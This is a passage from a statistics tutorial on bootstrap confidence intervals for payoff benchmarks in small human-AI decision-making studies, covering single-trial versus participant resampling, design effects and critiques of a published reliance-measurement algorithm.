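# Bootstrap confidence intervals for payoff estimates in small studies of human-AI decision making

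## Payoffs, benchmarks and what a confidence interval claims

The bootstrap is a statistical method for estimating how much a result, such as an average, would vary if researchers repeated the study. The analyst draws many artificial datasets from the real one, recomputes the result on each, and uses the spread of those results to measure uncertainty. A bootstrap confidence interval is a range built from that spread. Researchers who study human-AI decision making use these intervals to judge whether people with AI advice decide better than people alone, the AI alone, or an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Many of these studies are small, with a few thousand decisions from tens or hundreds of participants.

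The choice between those comparisons can change a study's conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. For 171 of those results, the experimenters had also measured the AI by itself, and there the human-AI combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone. On average, then, people gained from working with the AI, but the team would have done better to leave the task to its stronger member. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is not enough to infer the result of a new study. A team that outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone shows complementarity. The margin is often small, so what a study can conclude depends on the uncertainty around it.

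### The decision problem

To judge whether one set of decisions was better than another, a researcher needs a measure of decision quality. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out the parts of a decision problem. The state is a fact about the world that is uncertain when the person decides. The person observes a signal correlated with the state and chooses an action from a fixed set. A scoring rule assigns a numerical payoff to each combination of action and state. The problem also includes a data-generating model, the joint probability distribution of signals and states, which determines how much anyone could learn from the signal.

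*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The payoff is −100 for leaving it at home when it rains, −50 for carrying it on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. If the forecast puts the chance of rain at p, the expected payoff is −100p for leaving it and −50(1 − p) for carrying it, so carrying it is better when p is above one third. Someone who takes an umbrella on a 60% forecast has decided well even if the day stays dry. The standard is the best expected payoff given the signal, which here is the forecast, and luck evens out only over many decisions.

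Participants need to know the decision problem too. Hullman, Kale and Hartline checked 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, and found that only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best response. If participants don't know how they will be scored, their average payoff partly reflects their guesses about the task, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for that.

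In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Jessica Hullman (2025) argues that the ideal Bayesian agent serves as an upper bound and a point of comparison, not as a description of how people think. She is answering the common objection that people do not reason like such agents, and her answer seems right for the use here. The choice of scoring rule is still open to argument, and she advises trying several where people disagree about it.

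### A running example

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, imagine an experiment in which 200 participants each read the profiles of 20 defendants and predict whether each defendant will be re-arrested. Participants first judge all 20 profiles alone, then judge them again with an AI's recommendation and an explanation of it. They earn $0.50 for every correct answer in the second round. Half the participants see one style of explanation and half another, which matters only when comparing the two conditions. A trial is one decision by one participant on one item, here a profile, so the study yields 200 × 20 = 4,000 trials. Each trial is a row of data that holds the profile, the true outcome, the participant's first answer, the AI's recommendation and explanation, and the participant's final answer.

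The running example keeps this design, but the accuracies in the table are invented, and so is the detail that everyone judges the *same* 20 profiles. The payoffs apply the 50-cent rule to every answer, including those in the unpaid first round.

| Whose answers | Correct | Correct out of 4,000 | Mean payoff per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 60% | 2,400 | 30 cents |
| AI alone | 70% (14 of the 20 profiles) | 2,800 | 35 cents |
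| Participants with the AI | 72% | 2,880 | 36 cents |

The team averages 1 cent more per trial than the AI, which adds up to 80 extra correct answers, or $40, over the whole study. The average participant with AI advice gets 14.4 profiles right, while the AI gets 14. These figures alone don't show whether the lead is real or would disappear if someone ran the study again.

### Four quantities: B, R∅, R and Δ

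Let y be the true outcome, yᴴ the participant's first answer, yᴬᴵ the AI's answer and a the final decision. The scoring rule S(a, y) is 50 cents if a matches y and nothing otherwise. E is the expected value, the average over all the trials the study could have produced. Guo and Wu's 2024 framework has four quantities.

The behavioural payoff is what the assisted participants earn on average:

B = E[S(a, y)]

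In the example the observed B is 36 cents.

The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the human or always following the AI:

R∅ = max{ E[S(yᴴ, y)], E[S(yᴬᴵ, y)] }

Here that is the larger of 30 and 35 cents, so R∅ is 35. If B exceeds R∅, the team has achieved complementarity.

The rational benchmark is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who looks at the signal on each trial before choosing whose answer to follow. This signal, v, consists of the profile and both answers:

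R = E[ max{ E[S(yᴴ, y) | v], E[S(yᴬᴵ, y) | v] } ]

The vertical bar means "given". The two benchmarks differ in where the maximum is taken. For R∅, the decision-maker averages the payoffs first and then picks one policy for all trials, while for R, the decision-maker picks a policy on each trial and averages afterwards. Suppose that when the human and the AI disagree about defendants under 21, the human is right 64% of the time. On those trials, following the human earns 32 cents on average and following the AI earns 18. The ideal decision-maker would follow the human there and the AI elsewhere, and so would earn more than either fixed policy. If no signal changed which policy was better, R would equal R∅.

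The possible gain is the difference:

Δ = R − R∅

Δ is the most that choosing case by case could add. Since no trial pays more than 50 cents, Δ in the example cannot exceed 15 cents, and it is lower if both answers are wrong on some trials. A 1-cent lead would be a good result if Δ were 2 cents but a poor one if Δ were 10 cents.

These quantities can change how one reads an experiment. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they found R barely above R∅. The AI was so much better than the participants that a team had almost nothing to gain, whatever the explanations looked like. In a 2021 study with law-school admission questions, the assisted participants scored above R∅ in every condition but far below R.

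The symbol R∅, or something close to it, has other meanings in other papers. In the 2025 umbrella paper, Guo and colleagues use it for the best single action without any signal, such as never carrying an umbrella. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), where the advice comes from language models, the baseline is that of a rational decision-maker who has only the information available before the AI's contribution. A reviewer who sees "above baseline" should check which baseline is meant, because beating a policy of predicting "no re-arrest" for everyone is different from beating the AI.

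### Why payoffs and not rates of following the AI

Much of the field instead measures how often people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice counts as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of this kind and found no agreed metric.

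Rates of this sort can mislead even when everyone agrees on the formula. In the running example, a participant who always follows the AI earns $7.00 over 20 profiles, a dollar more than the average person alone, yet by the usual measure she over-relies on the AI for the six profiles it gets wrong. If she has average skill and goes back to her own first answers on a random half of the profiles, she can expect 13 correct answers instead of 14. Her over-reliance would fall because she would accept bad advice less often, but she would expect to earn 50 cents less.

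In a more extreme case from Guo and colleagues, the human and the AI are both uninformative, so every rate of following the AI from 0% to 100% earns about the same, and any distance from the "best" rate is meaningless. Payoffs also reflect the size of a mistake. When the two disagree, siding with the human costs 1 cent on average if the AI has a 51% chance of being right and 40 cents if it has a 90% chance, but a count of rejected advice weights both errors equally.

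Payoff comparisons depend on the scoring rule. The 50-cent rule treats a missed re-arrest and a false alarm as equally bad, which few judges would accept, and another rule could put the AI ahead again. Rates of following the AI are still useful for finding out why a team loses money.

### Sampling variation, standard error and coverage

The 36 cents is an estimate. Because of sampling variation, another 200 participants would have produced a different figure, perhaps 35.6 or 36.5, even if nothing about people or the AI had changed. The estimates from all the studies that could have been run form the sampling distribution, and the standard error is an estimate of that distribution's standard deviation.

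For right-or-wrong answers there is a textbook formula. If a share p of n independent answers is correct, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.72, n = 4,000 and 50 cents at stake, the standard error of B is

50 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 4,000) ≈ 0.35 cents

A 95% confidence interval for an average usually extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives 35.3 to 36.7 cents. The AI's 35 cents is below this interval, so the team's lead looks real. But the calculation assumes 4,000 unrelated decisions, and the study's decisions came from only 200 people and 20 profiles.

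The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, meant that over many repetitions, intervals computed in the same way contain the true value 95% of the time. This percentage is called the coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes the long run of intervals, not any single one, and that the stated coverage holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. If a method's true coverage is 70%, readers can't tell that from a nominal 95% interval alone.

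Few readers interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people understand such results. In one, about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, and experience made no meaningful difference. The test was strict, and other researchers have criticised it. Readers also often expect 95% of repeat studies' estimates to fall inside the first study's 95% interval, but the figure is nearer 83% because each repeat has its own sampling error.

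Coverage also depends on what counts as repeating the study. If a repetition recruits new participants but keeps the same 20 profiles, the AI will again get exactly 14 right, so its payoff stays at 35 cents. If it also draws new profiles, the AI's payoff can change too. An analyst has to choose between these definitions before calculating anything, because a 1-cent lead on these 20 defendants is a much narrower claim than a 1-cent lead on defendants in general.

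### The bootstrap principle

Nobody can run the study thousands of times to see the sampling distribution, so Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed a substitute. The bootstrap treats the n observations as the whole population, each with equal probability. It draws a new sample of size n from them with replacement, so some observations can appear more than once and others not at all, and computes the estimate on this resample. The distribution of the estimate over all such draws is then used in place of the unknown sampling distribution. In practice, a computer approximates this distribution by making many random draws.

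Efron's simplest case has the same form as the running example. Each observation is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and their average is x̄. Each draw in a resample is then 1 with probability x̄, so the average of the resample has variance x̄(1 − x̄)/n, which is the textbook formula. Drawing single trials from the 2,880 right and 1,120 wrong answers would therefore give the same 0.35 cents, so the bootstrap adds nothing here. It is useful for quantities such as R, which have no convenient formula, because the analyst can repeat the whole calculation on each resample.

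Resampling does not improve the estimate. Hesterberg (2014) points out in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the resampled averages centre on the observed value, not the true one. If the 200 participants happened to be unusually good, the averages from a million resamples would still cluster around the observed 36 cents.

Whether the spread is right depends on three conditions. The first is Hesterberg's rule that bootstrap samples have to be drawn the way the real sample was drawn. In the running example, researchers recruited people, and each person completed 20 trials. An analyst who draws single trials, as Guo and Wu's published procedure does, simulates a study in which 4,000 different people completed one trial each.

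The estimate also has to change smoothly as the data change. Efron sketched a proof for data with finitely many possible values, which requires the estimate to have a continuous derivative with respect to the share of observations at each value. B meets this condition easily, since altering one of 4,000 trials moves it by at most 0.0125 cents. The bootstrap is less reliable for estimates that depend on a few observations or jump between them. Hesterberg shows that it does poorly for the median of a small sample and fails for the largest value in a sample. R∅ and R both combine averaging with a maximum, so they need more care than B. R also overfits, because its "ideal" choices come from the same data used to score them.

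Finally, the sample must contain enough independent units. In Hesterberg's simulations, the width of the bootstrap distribution varied little between samples of 50 but substantially between samples of 9. Small samples also make the bootstrap standard error of an average too small, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). When he taught the method to staff of the UK Department of Work and Pensions, they wanted to use it on a welfare-fraud survey with two people in each stratum, which would have made their standard errors 29% too small. In the running example, n could be 4,000 trials, 200 participants or 20 profiles, depending on what the analyst takes to be independent. The factor hardly matters at 4,000 or 200, and even at 20 it shrinks the standard error by only 2.5%. The greater worry at 20 is whether so few profiles can show how much profiles differ.

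## Resampling single trials

The simplest version of the bootstrap treats every row of the data as a separate observation. For a study with n trials, the analyst:

1. computes B, R∅, R and Δ from the observed data;
2. draws n trials at random with replacement, keeping each row whole;
3. recomputes all four quantities on this resample, including any choice of policy that a benchmark requires;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000;
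5. sorts the 10,000 values of each quantity and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The rows have to stay whole because the payoffs within a row are related. An easy profile tends to be easy for the participant, the AI and the team. Computing every payoff on the same resample preserves that relationship and lets the analyst compute intervals for differences such as B − R∅.

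### One resample by hand

To illustrate the steps, the table lists six invented trials with payoffs in cents. The ideal decision-maker sees only whether the defendant is under 21, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Trial | Under 21? | Participant alone | AI alone | Participant with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | yes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | yes | 0 | 50 | 0 |
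| 5 | yes | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The participants average 25 cents alone and the AI averages 33.3, so R∅ is 33.3. B is 41.7. For defendants under 21, human answers earn 100 cents in total and AI answers earn 50, so the ideal decision-maker follows the human for those defendants and the AI for the rest. This strategy also earns 41.7 cents per trial, so Δ is 8.3.

Now suppose the computer draws trials 4, 1, 6, 4, 3 and 2. Trial 4 appears twice and trial 5 is missing.

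| Quantity | Observed | Resample |
|---|---|---|
| B | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| R∅ | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| R | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Δ | 8.3 | 0 |
| B − R∅ | +8.3 | −8.3 |

The team's lead has turned into a deficit of the same size. The ideal decision-maker's policy has changed too, because among the under-21s in the resample the AI now earns 100 cents and the human 50. Following the AI everywhere is now best, so the age signal adds nothing to the payoff. A computer could list all 46,656 ordered resamples of six trials, but with 4,000 trials it has to rely on random draws.

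### The interval for the running example

For B in the full study, these steps reproduce the textbook standard error of 0.35 cents and the interval of 35.3 to 36.7 cents. Only about 1 resample in 400 has a team score as low as the AI's observed 2,800 right answers.

That comparison holds the AI's payoff at exactly 35 cents, but in these resamples it also varies. If the team and the AI earn different payoffs on a share d of trials, the standard error of the lead is about 50√(d/4,000) cents. With d at 20%, the interval for the lead is 0.3 to 1.7 cents. It would include zero only if d were above roughly 42%, so by this method the team has probably beaten the AI.

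### Guo and Wu's Algorithm 7

The 2024 framework includes pseudocode for the whole calculation. The last part, Algorithm 7, quantifies uncertainty in much the same way. Its inputs include the data, a number of iterations T, a sample size k, the two scoring rules and three probability distributions estimated beforehand. Each iteration draws k rows and computes R∅, R, B and Rᵐ, the best payoff available at a participant's own rate of following the AI. The algorithm outputs T values of each.

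Guo and colleagues do not specify k or T, whether they draw with replacement, or how to turn the T values into an interval. They released their code and data with the paper, so a reviewer can check there to see what produced the published figures. The rest of this section discusses the procedure as they describe it.

The first choice to settle is the draw itself. They describe running the calculations "on the ratio of the sample", which suggests that k is a fraction of n, though they don't spell this out. If the draw is with replacement, the average of k rows has a standard error √(n/k) times that of the full data. If it is without replacement, the result shrinks by a further factor of √(1 − k/n), because two samples that each contain most of the rows can't differ much. For B in the running example, the standard errors in cents would be:

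| Rows drawn (k) | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3,200 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 1.12 | 1.06 |

The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions. Drawing 1,000 rows with replacement gives an interval of 34.6 to 37.4 cents, which includes the AI's 35. Drawing 3,200 without replacement gives 35.7 to 36.3, which excludes it and is half as wide as it should be. An analyst can correct the spread by multiplying it by √(k/n) when drawing with replacement or √(k/(n − k)) when drawing without, but it is simpler to draw n rows with replacement. R's sample function draws without replacement by default, so an analyst who used it to draw 4,000 of 4,000 rows would get the same data in a new order every time, and a standard error of zero.

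The second choice is whether to recompute the ideal decision-maker's beliefs for each resample. As written, Algorithm 7 takes the joint distribution of signals and states as an input and reuses it in every iteration, so the beliefs stay fixed while the rows used to score them change. R∅ does not stay fixed, because Algorithm 1 picks the better fixed policy again for each new set of rows. In the six-trial resample, an ideal decision-maker with fixed beliefs would still follow the human for defendants under 21. R would fall to 33.3 cents, R∅ would rise to 41.7, and Δ would be −8.3, even though having a signal can never make an ideal decision-maker do worse. Recomputing the beliefs prevents this, because choosing the best policy for each group earns at least as much on the same rows as using one policy for everybody.

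Recomputing the beliefs is also closer to the bootstrap principle, since a repeated study would produce new beliefs along with new data. The choice probably made little difference to the published results, because Guo and colleagues based their main figures on a version of R in which the signal is so detailed that it effectively reveals who was right. A resample then leads to the same beliefs as the full data. The choice matters more when signals are grouped into a few categories. In their 2025 paper on complementary information, Guo and colleagues advise cross-validating the model that supplies the beliefs, which means testing it on data it was not fitted to.

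The calculation of B has a smaller oddity. For each row, the pseudocode draws a final decision at random from those that people made given the same signal and true outcome, instead of using the decision recorded in that row. This returns the participant's own decision if every signal is unique, but in the running example, where 200 people judged the same 20 profiles, it would often return someone else's. The average payoff and its standard error stay the same as long as rows are drawn individually, but substituting other people's decisions obscures the differences between participants.

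### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Rᵐ separates two ways of falling short of R. People can follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they can follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the decision-maker sides with the AI:

γ = P(a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ)

Rᵐ is the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who must have the same γ as the participant but can choose which disagreements to give to the AI. The two losses are then

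reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by relying on the AI at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss is the payoff lost by relying on it in the wrong cases at that rate. Their sum is (R − B)/Δ, which is less than 1 if the team's payoff is above R∅ and more than 1 if it is below. Both losses become unstable when Δ is small.

Suppose a participant gets 12 of the 20 profiles right alone, while the AI gets 14. They disagree on eight profiles, and the AI is right on five of these and she is right on three. They agree on the other 12 and are right on nine. When she sees the AI's advice, she sides with it on six of the eight disagreements and is right on four of those. She keeps her own answer on the other two and is right on one. Her final score is 14, the same as the AI's.

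An ideal decision-maker who could tell which answer was right would score 17. One who had to side with the AI on six disagreements would choose the five where it was right and one where it was wrong, and score 16. Δ is three profiles, so her reliance loss is one third of Δ and her discrimination loss is two thirds. Advice to trust the AI a little less would address only the reliance loss.

This calculation requires all of a participant's trials together. The paper's Algorithm 6 sorts the rows by participant before it computes Rᵐ, but by then Algorithm 7 has already drawn the rows individually. In a resample of 4,000 rows, a participant has 20 rows on average, but the number commonly ranges from about 11 to 29, and only about 13 of their 20 original trials appear.

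Resampling single trials biases Rᵐ as well as adding noise. The participant above wrongly accepted the AI's answer twice and wrongly rejected it once. Those errors partly cancel, so her *rate* was off by only one profile. In a resample, one of the wrong acceptances may appear three times and the wrong rejection not at all. Averaged over many resamples, the mismatch is about 1.5 profiles instead of 1, so her reliance loss is about 50% too large. The problem gets worse with fewer rows. If each participant had just one trial, γ would be 0 or 1, the constrained decision-maker would have no choice left, and Rᵐ would equal B. Resampling whole participants avoids these problems because each participant keeps her own 20 trials.

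Another feature of Algorithm 6 has the opposite effect. It ranks *all* of a participant's trials by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be, counts the disagreements on which she sided with the AI, and assigns the AI's answer to that many trials from the top. For the participant above, the ranking starts with the five disagreements on which the AI was right, followed by the 12 agreements, where the choice makes no difference, and then the three disagreements on which she was right. She sided with the AI on six disagreements, so the constrained decision-maker takes the AI's answer on five disagreements and one agreement, and scores 17. The calculated loss from her over-reliance is therefore zero, although by the definition it is one profile. The released code may rank only the disagreements, in which case the problem is confined to the pseudocode. If it doesn't, the reported reliance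 losses are too small wherever people followed the AI too often.

### Three earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. All three used AI systems from 2021 or earlier, so the results are useful here for understanding the method, not for judging what AI can do now.

In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The reanalysis covers five conditions in which people saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with example reviews, a heatmap of influential words, a random heatmap, or a statement of the AI's accuracy. Lai and Tan had concluded that people decided better and trusted the AI more as it gave them more information, but the AI alone earned more than the assisted participants in every condition. It even earned more than Rᵐ, so people who followed the AI as often as the participants did would have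 earned less than the AI even if they had chosen the best cases in which to follow it. Guo and colleagues judged the design poorly suited to studying complementarity.

They also found that reliance loss was similar in the heatmap and accuracy conditions, but that discrimination loss was lower when people saw the AI's accuracy. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people recognise when the AI was the better judge, which is plausible but weakly supported. The figure is the same for every review, so it isn't obvious how it would help anyone choose between reviews. Both losses are also shares of a very small Δ.

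Bansal and colleagues' 2021 law-school admission study used multiple-choice questions and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The four conditions were no explanation, an explanation of the AI's top answer, explanations of its top two, and an adaptive mixture. Explanations brought no detectable improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that Rᵐ was very close to R in every condition and that most of the loss was discrimination loss. They concluded that explanations should help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones rather than adjust people's overall trust.

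This is their most useful finding for anyone designing such a system, but it is also the most vulnerable to the ranking problem in Algorithm 6. The participants over-relied, and the pseudocode can fail to penalize over-reliance. The conclusion could well hold under a corrected calculation, since a modest excess in γ need not lower the payoff much, but a reviewer should want to see that calculation. Section 4 discusses a later reanalysis of the same data, which raises a separate question about the items.

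The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), has the same subject as the running example. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a yes-or-no answer and as a probability. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the profile, and others made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the recommendation. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

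Guo and colleagues scored each answer a with 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 for a re-arrest and 0 otherwise, to put both kinds of answer on one scale. A yes-or-no answer scores 1 or 0, while a prediction of 70% for someone later re-arrested scores 0.91. The probabilities scored higher than the yes-or-no answers. Assisted probabilities also scored higher than unassisted ones, whereas advice barely changed the payoff of the yes-or-no answers. People who predicted first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. R∅ also differed between the arrangements, so equal average payoffs did not mean that the two groups had done equally well relative to what was possible.

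Participants who saw the AI's recommendation straight away gave no independent first answer, but R∅, R and γ all require one. In their formal description of the task, Guo and colleagues treat the human answer as a draw from the distribution of people's answers to the same profile. A "disagreement" in these participants' rows therefore means that the AI disagreed with the drawn answer, and the participant might have agreed with the AI all along. Resampling finished rows also leaves out the uncertainty from the draw, unless the analyst draws new answers in each resample.

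### What drawing single trials assumes

Resampling single trials is correct if each trial is an independent draw from the same population of trials. This would be true of a study in which each participant makes one decision, about an item picked at random for that participant. It isn't true of the running example. For example, the single-trial bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.36 cents for the AI's payoff of 35 cents. That is too large if a repeated study would keep the same profiles, because the AI's payoff would not change, and far too small if it would draw 20 new ones.

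The group that published Algorithm 7 had already recognised part of the difficulty in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), the framework on which the 2024 one builds. The goal there is to predict the scores that would result from many repetitions with new samples from the same population. The paper recommends statistical models that account for differences between participants, but it also allows analysts to sample directly from the observed results. Guo and colleagues used such a model for the experiment in their 2025 paper, in which 421 people each estimated 12 house prices without an AI and then with one. Their model lets people differ both in their average error and in how much their errors vary. Resampling single rows ignores those differences, which usually makes the interval for B too narrow.

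## When each participant contributes many trials

In the running example, the 200 participants differ in how carefully they read the profiles and how often they follow the AI, and some stop trusting it after one odd recommendation. These habits carry over from profile to profile, so a participant who does badly on the first ten will probably do worse than average on the last ten. Her twentieth trial adds less information about B than the first trial of somebody new. As a result, 4,000 trials from 200 people give less information about B than 4,000 trials from 4,000 people, and an analyst can calculate how much less.

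### The design effect

Suppose k participants each complete m trials, and the payoff of a single trial has variance σ². The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of that variance that lies between participants. It is also the correlation between the payoffs of any two trials by the same person. The variance of one participant's total payoff is

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first term is what m unrelated trials would give. The second comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different trials, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of her average payoff, and averaging over k unrelated participants divides it by k:

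Var(B) = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for km independent trials. The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies that variance.

With ρ = 0.1 and m = 20, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of this, about 1.7, from 0.35 cents to 0.60. The interval for the team widens from 35.3–36.7 cents to 34.8–37.2, which includes the AI's 35. The study contains about as much information on B as 1,380 independent trials would. Even a ρ of 0.06 would widen the interval enough to include 35.

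Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences between people. If each participant judged an unlimited number of profiles, their accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of them would score between 58% and 86%. An analyst can check for this by comparing the standard deviation of participants' scores with the value expected if all trials were independent. For scores out of 20, that value is 2.0, whereas with ρ = 0.1 the standard deviation is 3.4. The square of 3.4/2.0 is the design effect.

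The table keeps 4,000 trials and ρ = 0.1 but spreads the trials over different numbers of people.

| Participants | Trials each | Design effect | Standard error of B (cents) | 95% interval (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 35.3–36.7 |
| 800 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 35.2–36.8 |
| 200 | 20 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 34.8–37.2 |
| 40 | 100 | 10.9 | 1.17 | 33.7–38.3 |

Researchers who want a narrower interval should usually recruit more people rather than give the same people more profiles. Doubling the number of profiles to 40 would lower the standard error only from 0.60 to 0.56 cents, and no number of profiles could bring it below 0.50. Doubling the number of participants instead would lower it to 0.43.

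The formula applies to any grouped data, and two recent evaluations of language models show how much group size matters. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals by four models, using 200 sets of papers with six comparisons per set. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the intervals by only 11–27%, which by the formula implies a ρ of about 0.05 to 0.12. The ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

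Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, the benchmark would be too small to detect four of the nine gaps between models adjacent in the ranking with the conventional 80% probability. Allowing for grouping by subject raised the number of undetectable gaps to six. Subjects average about 860 questions, so a ρ of only 0.002 would nearly triple the variance.

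### Resampling whole participants

The participant bootstrap builds this grouping into the resamples, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate ρ. Only the draw differs from the single-trial version. For the running example, the analyst:

1. draws 100 participants with replacement from the 100 in the first condition, and 100 from the 100 in the second;
2. copies all 20 trials of each participant drawn, and gives each copy a new participant number;
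3. recomputes all the quantities on this resample, and repeats the process as before.

When a resample includes the same participant twice, each copy needs its own new participant number so that the two count as separate people with 20 trials each. If both copies keep the old number, software that groups rows by participant will merge them into one person with 40 trials, which distorts anything calculated per participant, such as Rᵐ.

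Drawing separately from each condition is called stratifying. The researchers assigned 100 people to each condition and would do so again if they repeated the study, but an unstratified draw would often include as few as 90 or as many as 110 people from one condition. If the two explanation styles led to different payoffs, this changing mix would add variation to the overall B that would not occur across repeats of the study. In a study where each person sees both styles, there are no separate groups to stratify, and all of a participant's trials should be drawn together.

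For B alone, the analyst can check the code with a simple calculation that gives nearly the same answer. She averages each participant's payoff over their 20 trials, takes the standard deviation of the 200 averages (about 8.5 cents here) and divides by √200, which gives 0.60 cents.

Since everybody judged the same 20 profiles, the AI earns exactly 35 cents in every resample of participants. The interval for the team's lead is therefore −0.2 to 2.2 cents, compared with 0.3 to 1.7 cents when resampling single trials. The wider interval is the right one for a repeat of the study with new people and the same profiles. The next section covers new profiles.

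When participants complete different numbers of trials, the number of trials in the resample changes from draw to draw, and the analyst has to decide how to define B. Dividing the total payoff by the total number of trials gives more weight to participants who completed more trials, while averaging the participants' averages weights everyone equally. Both are legitimate, but they can give different results, so it is better to choose before seeing which one favours the team.

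### Why not draw trials within participants as well?

In most studies, drawing participants and then drawing 20 trials from each of them counts the noise from the trials twice. A participant's observed average already includes the luck of her 20 trials, so the spread of averages across participants reflects both that luck and real differences between people.

In the running example, the variance of one participant's average payoff is about 73 (in squared cents), with about 50 from lasting differences between people and 23 from chance variation over 20 trials. The participant bootstrap reproduces the full 73. Also resampling the trials within each participant adds nearly 22 more, which raises the standard error from 0.60 to 0.69 cents and makes the interval 14% too wide. If people didn't differ, the interval would be about 40% too wide. This second draw would also give a participant some profiles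 twice and others not at all, which brings back the bias in Rᵐ that single-trial resampling causes.

Resampling only the trials within each participant makes sense when the participants are the whole population of interest. For example, a hospital may want to know only whether its own six radiologists benefit from an AI. The analyst can then keep all six in every resample and redraw only their cases, as long as the conclusion is applied only to those six.

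### A check on published house-price results

A reader can often use the design effect to test a published result without the data. In the 2025 house-price experiment, with 421 people and 12 houses each, Guo and colleagues measured how much the average percentage error fell between the unassisted round and the assisted one. Some participants saw SHAP values, a standard measure of how much each feature of a house raised or lowered the AI's estimate. Others saw the same values with highlights on the features where the AI had information that people tended to miss. Guo and colleagues devised the highlights, and their main question was whether the highlights helped.

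With the better-suited of two AIs, the 70 people who saw highlights cut their error by 6.94 percentage points, with an interval of 6.50 to 7.38. The paper lists 840 observations for this condition and a standard deviation of 6.53 points. For 840 independent observations, the half-width of the interval should be

1.96 × 6.53/√840 ≈ 0.44

which is the half-width that the paper reports. The same formula comes within 0.02 points of the reported half-width in all six conditions. The p-values in the appendix also match tests that count every trial as a separate observation.

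The SHAP condition without highlights had 948 observations from 79 people, a standard deviation of 6.42 and an error reduction of 5.88 points. The condition with highlights therefore leads by 1.06 points, with a standard error of 0.31 if trials are independent. This lead would remain significant at the 5% level with a design effect of up to about 3.1, which corresponds to a ρ below about 0.19 with 12 trials per person. Guo and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter because they ran four, and this lowers the limit on ρ to 0.08.

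| Comparison | Lead (points) | Highest ρ at the 5% level | Highest ρ with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights vs SHAP alone | 1.06 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Highlights vs no explanation | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Highlights with the better-suited AI vs with the other AI | 1.63 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The third result looks fairly safe. The first two would still hold after the correction only if people differed less than they do in the running example. They might, because the outcome is the difference between two rounds by the same person, which removes some of the variation between people. But people also vary in how far they move towards an AI's estimate, and those who guess badly on their own have more room to improve.

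This arithmetic on reported numbers doesn't prove how Guo and colleagues computed them. The standard deviations may describe predictions from the paper's regression model, which allows for differences between participants, rather than the raw trials. In the highlights condition, people's final guesses differed from their first ones by 40% of the house's price on average, so 6.53 points seems a small spread for raw changes in error. If the standard deviations do describe the model's predictions, the limits on ρ in the table don't apply as they stand. Guo and colleagues released their data and code, and resampling the 421 participants would settle the question.

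### Participants who play far more than others

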